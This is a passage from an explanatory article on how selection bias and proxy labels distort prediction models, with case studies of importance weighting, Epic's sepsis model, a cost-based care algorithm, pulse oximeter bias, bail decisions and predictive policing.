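| New loss, larger weights | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| Cross-entropy, usual weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 84.9% |
| New loss, larger weights, stopped early | 63.5% | 85.9% |

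With the new loss, the weights add four points for the animals and two for the portraits, and larger weights add more. The practical case for using them together is weaker, because ordinary cross-entropy with the usual weights did about as well on the animals, and better on the portraits, if training was stopped early. After careful tuning, the new loss reached 67.3% on the animals, but a rival method reached 69.3%.

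Wang and colleagues also found that $q(x)/p(x)$ is the wrong weight for a classifier that fits its training data perfectly. In a simplified problem with two clusters of points and far more dimensions than records, they proved that the rarer class needs a weight of about the cube of the imbalance ratio, or about 1,000 instead of 10 when the ratio is ten to one. This weight balances the pull of the two classes on the boundary throughout training. In the same problem, the maximum-margin classifier misclassifies at least one test case in eight when the imbalance is severe.

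Wang and colleagues chose both the power and the stopping point by checking accuracy on held-out validation images, and the best power differed between the two sets of images. For early stopping, they weighted the validation images to resemble the test set. So a developer still needs to know the make-up of the target population and have some labelled examples of every group in it.

Discarding data did surprisingly well on the portraits. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves about 132 of 3,255 images, while the full weighted set has an effective sample size of about 470 by Kish's formula. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 72% after discarding, compared with 43% for weighted cross-entropy and 53% for the new loss. The 72% figure has a standard error of nearly nine points, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Kish's formula describes the precision of an average and is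 a poor guide to what a network learns from 33 images per group.

### When weights are unnecessary

For covariate shift, Gogolashvili and colleagues showed that the need for weights depends on whether the model can represent the true relationship. Suppose the outcome is exactly $x^2$, but the model can fit only straight lines. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line is $x - 1/6$. If it is spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best line is $3x - 13/6$. A line fitted to data mostly from the lower range therefore fits a population in the upper range badly, and weights correct this as far as a straight line allows. A model that can also fit curves recovers $x^2$ from either range, so weights make no difference.

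Gogolashvili and colleagues proved a general version of this result for kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the data grow, the predictions approach the model's best approximation for the mix of cases that the weights describe. The weights affect that approximation only when the model cannot represent the true relationship. This can happen even with a very flexible model, for example when it draws only smooth curves and the true relationship has a sudden jump.

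This helps explain why large networks often handle covariate shift without weights. But the result is for large samples, so it does not cover a set of 33 portraits. It also does not apply when selection depends on the outcome.

### Reweighting in language models

Developers of large language models still commonly weight their training data. According to *Data Optimization for LLMs (2026)*, a survey of the field, they weight either single examples or whole domains, meaning sources of text. Testing every mixture of domains on a large model would take too much computation, so some developers test mixtures on small models and use the best one to train the large model. This works because the mixtures rank similarly on small and large models.

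These weights usually come from performance on a validation set instead of the ratio $q(x)/p(x)$. They probably have a lasting effect because most sentences can continue in many ways, so a language model cannot predict every next word correctly. Like a simple model, it always has errors to trade off.

Reweighting does not always work well. *Thumb on the Scale (2025)* cites research that found larger models respond less to weights than smaller ones. *Filter-then-Weight (2026)* tested a method that chooses useful examples during fine-tuning and then weights them. Weights calculated from the raw gradients, which are the changes to the model's parameters computed from each example, made performance worse than no weighting. The weights helped once the calculation accounted for how the training algorithm rescales those changes.

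*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts (2025)* weights the examples used to teach a model human preferences, some of which may come from unreliable sources. A classifier estimates how closely each example resembles the target distribution. This requires a trusted set of human-labelled examples for comparison, which serves the same purpose as a random reference sample in a survey.

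### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals face the same problem with fewer records and higher stakes. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released its sepsis model, a logistic regression that rescored each patient every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the coefficients were fixed, so every hospital used the same formula regardless of its patients.

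Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%). It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, only 12% of which involved sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

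The training data came from only three healthcare systems, but the outcome labels were at least as important a problem. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, on how Epic had defined sepsis. The company had relied on billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would notice sepsis. The Michigan team used a different definition and left out scores from after a clinician had stepped in. The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 thus reflects changes in both the hospital and the measurement, and nobody has separated their effects.

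Differences between patients did matter, though. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83 across independent evaluations. TechTarget reported that a review by Northwell Health researchers put the average at 0.65.

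Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses decision trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four healthcare systems, after each had tuned it.

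| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score above which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is much better than the original, which scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. Tuning on local records gives a model examples from its target population, which importance weights are meant to approximate. But Wong and colleagues could not tell how much the tuning contributed, because no site ran the new version without it.

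Large differences between hospitals remained even after tuning. The score threshold that catches 60% of cases is 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so an alert threshold from one hospital could be useless in another. The model did better at hospitals where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops later in a hospital stay.

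The last row of the table reflects a selection effect. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the test excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. In Michigan, the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases. Early warning would have done little for patients already septic on arrival, but a hospital that expected the model to catch 60% of all its cases would be disappointed.

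The new labels also depend partly on clinicians, because the definition counts only patients who had a culture taken and received antibiotics. The labels therefore miss untreated sepsis, and an alert could appear correct because it prompted a doctor to order both. Wong and colleagues found no change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

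Models do not always perform worse in a new hospital. When Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, to 205,005 emergency visits at a community health system, its AUC was between 0.91 and 0.96.

### A bound on performance in an unseen population

Developers want to know how badly a model might perform before it is used in hundreds of hospitals. They cannot learn this from ordinary importance weighting if the population's records omit some causes of selection. Liu and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the model's average loss. Like Manski and Molinari's limits on infection rates, this bound assumes the worst case for the missing information.

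The method needs the full distribution of at least one cause of selection in the target population, such as income. For every other variable it needs only the average and the variance. Let $u$ stand for the selection variables with full population records and $v$ for the others. For a patient with features $x$ and outcome $y$, the method multiplies the loss by

$$\frac{q(u)}{p(u)} \times \frac{\max_v\, p(x, y \mid u, v)}{p(x, y \mid u)}$$

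The first fraction is the usual importance weight. The second compares how common this kind of patient is in the group where it is most common with how common it is overall, among sampled patients with the same $u$.

Suppose selection depends only on disability, not on income or education. The model misclassifies 10% of patients without a disability and 40% of those with one. In the hospital's data, 10% of patients are disabled, so the error rate is 13%. If records are divided only into those the model classifies correctly and those it misclassifies, each misclassified record gets a weight of 0.40/0.13, or about 3.1, and the bound is 40%. If 25% of the target population is disabled, the true error rate there is 17.5%. The bound holds in this case but is very loose, because it allows for a population in which everybody is disabled.

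The developer also has to know which variables belong in $v$. To choose them, Liu and colleagues search for weights that make the sample's averages match the population's, and keep the variables that clearly influence those weights. The bound mainly assumes that $u$ and $v$ together include every cause of selection related to the features or the outcome, and that every kind of patient in the population appears in the sample. The loss must also never be negative, which is true of most measures of error.

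They tested the bound on 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American health research programme, by simulating selection so that the true loss was known. They used only prediction tasks in which the selection noticeably harmed the model. The bound was at or above the true loss in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for weighting by the fully recorded variables alone and 74% to 79% for methods that match population averages. On fully synthetic data, the figures were 90% for the bound and 29% to 50% for the alternatives. This comparison favours the bound somewhat, because the alternatives are designed to estimate the true loss itself and should fall below it fairly often.

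The bound was also tighter than the disability example might suggest. In All of Us it exceeded the true log loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes, by 0.06 on average and by less than 0.17 in 95% of cases. However, the method's weights were unstable. Their average design effect, the number of records divided by Kish's effective number, was 26, so 1,000 records counted as only about 38. Liu and colleagues list this high variance among the method's limitations.

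A test with real selection used MIMIC-IV, which has records of more than 200,000 patients from a single Boston hospital, as the sample and All of Us as the target population. For high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound closely matched the actual increase in loss, and the alternatives did much worse. But All of Us consists of volunteers, so it doesn't perfectly represent the whole country.

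The bound is least reliable when the sample is small or the selection is strong, because some kinds of patient are then missing from the data and the estimate can fall below the true loss. Liu and colleagues offer checks for this, such as a warning when the design effect is far above a limit set by the user (a cautious limit might be 10). Their main method handles only a modest number of categorical variables, so it would not suit image classifiers. For text, *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift (2026)* derives bounds on a language model's performance from the assumed strength of the variables that the reweighting leaves out.

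Liu and colleagues suggest that developers could have avoided the problems with Epic's model if they could have predicted how it would perform across the country. A bound of this kind might have alerted them to differences between patients. But it relies on the recorded outcomes being correct, and Epic's came from billing codes, so the estimate for every hospital would have measured how well the model predicted those codes.

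## Health costs and pulse oximeters: when the recorded value is wrong

Epic's billing codes were a proxy label, a recorded outcome that developers train on in place of the one that matters. Importance weights can't correct the error in a proxy label, which is especially harmful when its size differs between groups. The error differed between groups in a score that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, and it also differs in pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip.

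### Choosing patients for extra care

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisers use commercial algorithms to find the patients with the greatest need. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' later health records.

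The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm calculated each year's score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but not race. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctors decided whether they qualified.

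At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The gap in long-term blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

Counting patients by race would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the threshold, so the algorithm seemed, if anything, to favour them. But Black patients were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the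 Black share of patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Accurate about cost, biased about illness

The algorithm's training target was a patient's total medical spending in the following year. To check it, the researchers asked whether patients with the same score $R$ had the same average outcome $Y$ whatever their race:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

A score that meets this condition is calibrated across the two groups for that outcome. The condition nearly held for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The condition failed for illness at every level of the score.

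The two results are compatible because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient with the same expected cost as a white patient is therefore usually sicker. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the algorithm's cost predictions were already correct.

Obermeyer and colleagues list several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Even insured patients may lack transport or time away from work or childcare, and many Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust the health system. In a randomised trial in Oakland, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black. The pattern of spending fits these explanations, with Black patients having lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists but higher costs for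 emergency visits and dialysis.

### Changing the target

The researchers then trained three new models using the same patients, inputs and method, but a different target for each. One model predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model, the table describes the 3% of held-out patients with the highest predictions.

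| Training target | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

The models are similarly accurate by the usual measures, and a developer could justify any of the targets. But the share of Black patients in the chosen group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom.

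The 26.7% figure is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve than the simulation's 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year being predicted, information that developers don't have in advance.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled the same number from each score level but picked them at random. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

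Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national sample of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. This figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because chronic conditions were both part of the new target and the measure used to evaluate it.

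### Why weights can't repair a wrong value

Suppose a health system has records for all of its 10,000 patients, 5,000 in group A and 5,000 in group B. In each group, 1,000 people (20%) are seriously ill. The records include whether each patient had high costs, but not whether they were ill. In group A, 90% of the ill patients had high costs, but in group B only 50% did, because the others had trouble getting care. In both groups, 5% of the healthy patients also had high costs, for example after an accident.

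| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with high costs | 900 | 500 |
| Ill, without high costs | 100 | 500 |
| Healthy, with high costs | 200 | 200 |
| Healthy, without high costs | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Share with high costs | 22% | 14% |
| Share who are ill | 20% | 20% |

A model that can distinguish the groups will predict an average risk of 22% in group A and 14% in group B. The data include every patient, so the correct importance weight for each record is 1. A developer who suspects bias might count each group B record ten times, but this multiplies both the 700 patients with high costs and the 5,000 patients in the group by ten, so the share stays at 14%.

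A better target would solve the problem, even if it were imperfect. If another record flagged as ill 70% of the ill patients and 5% of the healthy ones in both groups, the estimated illness rate would be 18% in each. That is too low, but a programme that used the record to allocate places would treat the groups equally.

Another solution is to accurately measure a small random part of the dataset, called a validation subsample. Suppose doctors examine 500 random patients from each group. In group B, they should find about 70 patients with high costs, of whom 50 are ill, and 430 without, of whom 50 are also ill. Applying those proportions to all of group B gives 700 × 50/70 + 4,300 × 50/430 = 1,000 ill patients, which is correct.

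The cost records still help after such a correction, but they help less in a group where they are less accurate. An estimate of the share of ill people from the 500 examinations alone would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. Adding the cost records for everyone reduces this to about 1.0 in group A but only to 1.5 in group B.

The third solution is to model the error. With a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 50% in group B, the Rogan–Gladen formula from the antibody surveys gives 20% for both groups. Each group needs its own error rates, because using the average sensitivity of 70% for everybody gives 26% for group A and 14% for group B, a wider gap than in the raw records. Those rates usually also have to come from a validation subsample, which needs enough people from each group.

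### How skin affects a pulse oximeter

It is hard to say what an accurate measurement of health care need would be. Blood oxygen is simpler, because a laboratory machine can measure it directly in arterial blood. The result, called arterial saturation, is the percentage of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) that is loaded with oxygen. Drawing arterial blood is painful and slow, so hospitals mostly rely on pulse oximeters.

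A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs the two kinds of light differently from haemoglobin without it. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, and the device measures how much the light coming through changes ($\Delta T$) relative to its average ($\bar T$). It then converts the ratio of the two changes into a reading:

$$R = \frac{\Delta T_{\text{red}} / \bar T_{\text{red}}}{\Delta T_{\text{infrared}} / \bar T_{\text{infrared}}}, \qquad \text{reading} = C_1 - C_2 \times R$$

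Dividing by the average is meant to cancel the effect of anything that absorbs a steady share of the light, such as skin. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, explain why the effect of skin doesn't cancel completely. The light-emitting diodes in these devices produce a band of wavelengths, typically more than 20 nanometres wide. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs the shorter wavelengths in the band more strongly, so the light that gets through is shifted towards the longer ones. Blood with and without oxygen differ less in how they absorb red light at these longer wavelengths, so $R$ comes out too small and the reading too high.

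Manufacturers find $C_1$ and $C_2$ by comparing the device's readings with measurements of arterial blood from volunteers, about 85% of whom usually have light skin. Recruiting more people with dark skin only reweights the data, which shifts the error between groups without removing it. Suppose a device reads one point higher on dark skin than on light skin at the same true saturation. With 85% light-skinned volunteers, the best constants make it read 0.15 points too low on light skin and 0.85 too high on dark skin. With equal numbers, it reads half a point too low on light skin and half a point too high on dark skin, so the one-point gap remains.

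### How often low oxygen goes unnoticed

The problem became widely known in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in two large groups of American hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that seldom causes alarm, the true saturation was below 88% in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients, according to the teaching case *The Silent Saboteur*. Doctors call this occult hypoxaemia, low oxygen that the device has missed.

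Later studies mostly found a smaller gap in the same direction. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports occult hypoxaemia in 9.6% of readings from Black children and 5.8% of those from white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans on general wards, found that an accurate reading earlier in the stay was a less reliable sign for Black patients that a later normal reading was right.

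Much of this evidence has weaknesses. *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy*, a systematic review, rated 28 of 44 studies as having a high risk of bias, partly because hospital records often have a time gap between the oximeter reading and the blood test. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* objects that most of the recent studies pooled devices from several manufacturers. The recent studies also usually recorded race instead of skin tone, so they too relied on a proxy.

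Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, avoided these problems. They tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had given to COVID-19 patients for use at home. Staff in 24 English intensive care units took readings immediately before drawing arterial blood from 903 patients, producing 11,018 pairs of measurements. They measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, which records reflected colour, and recruited extra patients with darker skin.

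Readings were on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, depending on the oximeter model. But patients at home were told to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and a small shift in readings moves many people across that threshold. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for patients with dark skin, and in 1.2% to 26.9% for those with light skin. Patients with dark skin had fewer false alarms.

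The choice of device mattered at least as much as skin tone. The best model on dark skin missed 7.6% of these cases, while the worst on light skin missed 26.9%. The patients were on ventilators, so the rates may differ for people at home, but the difference between models is a strong reason to publish results for each one.

### Treatment decisions and prediction models

Doctors use oximeter readings to decide who stays in hospital and who gets oxygen at home, so a reading that is too high can delay treatment. How often this happens is uncertain. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found that patients with occult hypoxaemia (low oxygen that the oximeter misses) had worse outcomes than others, and that Black patients with it may have received poorer treatment than white patients with it. It described the evidence as insufficient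 for firm conclusions. Few studies had looked at outcomes, and most of those did so indirectly. Patients with occult hypoxaemia may also be sicker to begin with.

The error carries over to prediction models that use oximeter readings. A warning system trained mostly on light-skinned patients would treat a reading of 94% as carrying the risk it does for them, and so underestimate the danger for patients with darker skin. Overall accuracy may not reveal this. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested models that estimate the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood from the oximeter reading. The neural network's typical error was only about 5% larger for Black patients than for white patients. However, this measure squares the errors, which removes their direction, so a model that usually overestimated oxygen pressure in one group could still score well.

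A model may also pick up a patient's ethnicity from errors in oximeter readings. In *Bias in vital signs?*, models predicted ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, with an AUC of 0.72 when the saturation came from an oximeter and 0.60 when it came from arterial blood. A model trained on an accurate target could use this information to correct the readings, but one trained on a target like cost could use it to predict lower spending for Black patients.

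### Correcting the readings

Benner and colleagues built a simple model of the error from published averages. For Black patients, readings were 1.16 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 4.48. For white patients the figures were 0.44 and 3.80. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true saturation is below 88% is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\text{reading} - 88 - \text{average error}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

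where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. At a reading of 94%, this gives 14% for Black patients and 7% for white patients. Across all readings of 92% or more, the model puts the risk for Black patients at 2.1 times that for white patients, close to the 1.84 that a meta-analysis had found.

Subtracting the extra 0.72 points from Black patients' readings would lower their 14% risk only to about 11%, because their readings also vary more. To have the same 7% risk as a white patient with a reading of 94%, a Black patient would need a reading of about 96%. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* describes an earlier proposal by Jubran and Tobin to use targets of 92% for white patients and 95% for Black patients.

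Separate thresholds by race would be crude because skin tone varies widely within each group, so measured skin tone would be a better basis. The error model also assumes the same average error at every oxygen level, but Martin and colleagues found that all five devices read too high when oxygen was low and too low when it was high.

Fixing the device would remove the need to correct its readings. A laser emits almost a single wavelength, so melanin can barely shift the light's average wavelength by absorbing some wavelengths more than others. In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a pilot study, a prototype gave nearly the same readings on dark and light skin, while readings from ordinary devices diverged as oxygen fell. Benner and colleagues estimate that such devices would cut occult hypoxaemia by 83% in Black patients and 65%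 in white patients. These figures are rough because they extrapolate a line through two group averages to skin with no melanin.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been slow to address inaccurate pulse oximeter readings. According to the FDA's *Pulse Oximeters*, the agency warned about them in 2021, consulted its advisers in 2022 and 2024, and issued draft guidance for manufacturers in January 2025. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the draft recommends testing on more participants, in laboratories and in ordinary care, using a standard scale of skin tones. The draft also recommends a prominent label on devices that perform comparably across skin tones, according to MedTech Dive.

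The draft guidance is not binding, and the FDA has not finished it. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only among documents "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the agency made the final version a second-tier priority for the next twelve months. The 2013 guidance remains current until the final version appears. Wider testing would let buyers avoid the worst devices, but it would not remove the effect of melanin.

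### When every target is a proxy

Replacing cost with chronic conditions still leaves a proxy for health as the target. A condition enters the records only when a doctor diagnoses it, so a patient who can't get to a clinic has few diagnoses as well as low costs. If doctors had missed a fifth of the Black patients' conditions, the 4.8 conditions recorded at the programme's threshold would really be 6. The new target would still favour white patients, though less than cost did.

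The objection is correct, but some targets are still better than others. Fairness between groups depends on whether the error differs between them, and researchers can look for such differences by comparing proxies that go wrong for different reasons. Blood tests and blood pressure, which don't depend on what a hospital charged, confirmed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that conventional checks would have accepted cost as a target, because it is a reliable record of how much care people use. Those checks don't test whether people with the same needs use the same amount of care.

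Whether a record is a proxy depends on its use. An insurer budgeting for next year's claims needs to predict cost, and the original score suited that purpose well. Hospitals wanted to know who would benefit most from extra care, and they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. But neither cost nor illness measures benefit. A hospital could estimate benefit by offering extra care to a random subset of eligible patients and comparing their later health with that of the rest.

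Comparing proxies also fails to reveal errors that they share. Costs, diagnoses and routine blood tests all require contact with the health system, so they could agree with one another and still undercount illness in the same group. To detect the undercount, researchers would have to examine a random sample of people, including those who never go to a doctor.

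## Bail and policing data: outcomes recorded only where a decision allowed it

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. The judge has to predict whether the defendant would miss the court date or commit another crime. Court records later show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Such records have selective labels, meaning outcomes that exist only where an earlier decision allowed people to see them. Similarly, banks learn about repayment only from people who got a loan, and employers learn about productivity only from people they hired.

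*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a defendant may also stay in jail because they can't raise the bail a judge has set. Outcomes can therefore be missing more often for poor defendants, even those the judge was willing to release.

Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. Forty of them have relatives at the hearing who promise to bring them to court for trial, and the judge releases only those 40. Four of them (10%) reoffend. Of the 60 in jail, 24 would have reoffended if released. A model trained on the released defendants predicts a 10% risk for all 100, but the true risk is 28%. As in the cough study, held-out records would not reveal the error, and reweighting can't correct it because the records contain nothing about the relatives.

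De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, add that some defendants may be ineligible for bail. These defendants never appear in the outcome data, so reweighting the people who were released cannot represent them. The researchers suggest using agreement among experts to supply the missing outcomes. If judges consistently jail a certain kind of defendant, the model treats those defendants as people who would have reoffended. This gives those defendants labels, but the labels will include any prejudice the judges share.

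### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how many defendants they release. Some courts assign cases more or less at random, so their lenient and strict judges see similar defendants on average. The lenient judges' records therefore show what happened to some of the kinds of people a strict judge would have jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test based on this, called contraction.

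Suppose a lenient and a strict judge each see 1,000 defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 reoffend. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 105 reoffend. To test a model, the analyst has it rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk and removes the 200 riskiest. If 90 of the 180 reoffenders are among those 200, the other 90 are among the remaining 700. The model and the strict judge have then each released 700 of 1,000 defendants, and the model's group has 15 fewer reoffenders. All of these outcomes are on record because a judge released everyone in both groups.

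The method can only test policies at least as strict as the most lenient judge's. It also favors the model somewhat, because the 100 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail under the model too. If lenient judges are unusually good at spotting the most dangerous defendants, their skill improves the model's measured results. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

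Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the idea to more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the outcomes of released defendants, then simulated a court that jailed people in order of predicted risk. In the main analysis, crime meant failing to appear in court. With the same number of people in jail, crime fell by up to 24.7%. With the same amount of crime, the court could jail up to 41.9% fewer people.

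This simulation has no recorded outcomes for people whom the judges jailed and the model would release, so it uses those of released defendants with similar records. This assumes that the judges' unrecorded impressions add no information about risk. The comparison of lenient and strict judges was a check on that assumption, and the model did better there too. Another finding uses only recorded outcomes. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear, so the judges' impressions did not pick out the safe defendants in this group.

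Later work is more careful about what judges may know. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and uses the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects who gets released but not how people behave after release. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when judges see information missing from the records, the data give only a range of possible results for a model, as with Manski and Molinari's infection rates, unless the analyst adds assumptions.

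Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's finding that at least 32% of the judges studied might benefit from machine predictions in bond decisions. The estimate covers only what released defendants do, not the harm to people jailed before trial, who may lose a job or a home.

### A randomised trial of a risk score

In practice, the benefits have been smaller than these simulations suggest. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) concluded in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that algorithms in criminal justice had often helped less than expected and had sometimes done harm.

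In 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published a way to test such tools under selective labels. They applied it to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the method as an improvement on existing heuristics.

A judge can err by releasing someone who reoffends or by jailing someone who would not have. Nobody can count the needless jailings directly. But if scores are provided in randomly chosen cases, the groups with and without scores contain about the same number of people who would not reoffend. Each of those people is either free, and so recorded as not reoffending, or jailed needlessly.

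Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Judges with the score release 585 people who stay out of trouble, and judges without it release 560, so the score has prevented 25 needless jailings, although nobody knows how many remain. If judges with the score also release 165 people who reoffend, compared with 140 without it, the score has caused 25 more mistaken releases and the total number of errors is unchanged.

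In the Wisconsin trial, the score did not make judges' decisions on cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judges with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions worse. These findings are hard to reconcile with the New York results. The Wisconsin score was a simple points system, while the New York model learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases, so a better model might have done better in Wisconsin. The New York gains also come from a simulated court that always follows the model, whereas real judges can ignore its advice.

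### Patrols that follow earlier patrols

Police records have the same gap, since officers discover crimes only in the places they visit. Predictive policing software also creates a feedback loop, because its forecasts influence where officers go next and therefore which crimes enter its data. COVID-19 testing had a similar loop when it followed the contacts of known cases.

PredPol was the best known of these programs. It assumed that a crime makes further crimes nearby more likely for a while, much as an earthquake has aftershocks. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran it on police records and compared its forecasts with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on public health surveys. In the simulation, the program repeatedly sent officers back to the same neighbourhoods. Black residents would have faced targeted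 policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

In Oakland, police records differed far more between two areas than estimated drug use did. Police recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most records and 7 in another area chosen at random, a ratio of 87 to 1. Estimated drug use in the first area was only 1.6 times as high, at 3.69 incidents a day against 2.36. The surveys behind the estimates also have errors, since people may lie about drugs, but they would have to be extremely wrong to explain the difference in police records.

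Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a simple model of an urn. It holds balls of two colours, each colour standing for a district, in proportion to past crime records. Drawing a ball sends an officer to the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

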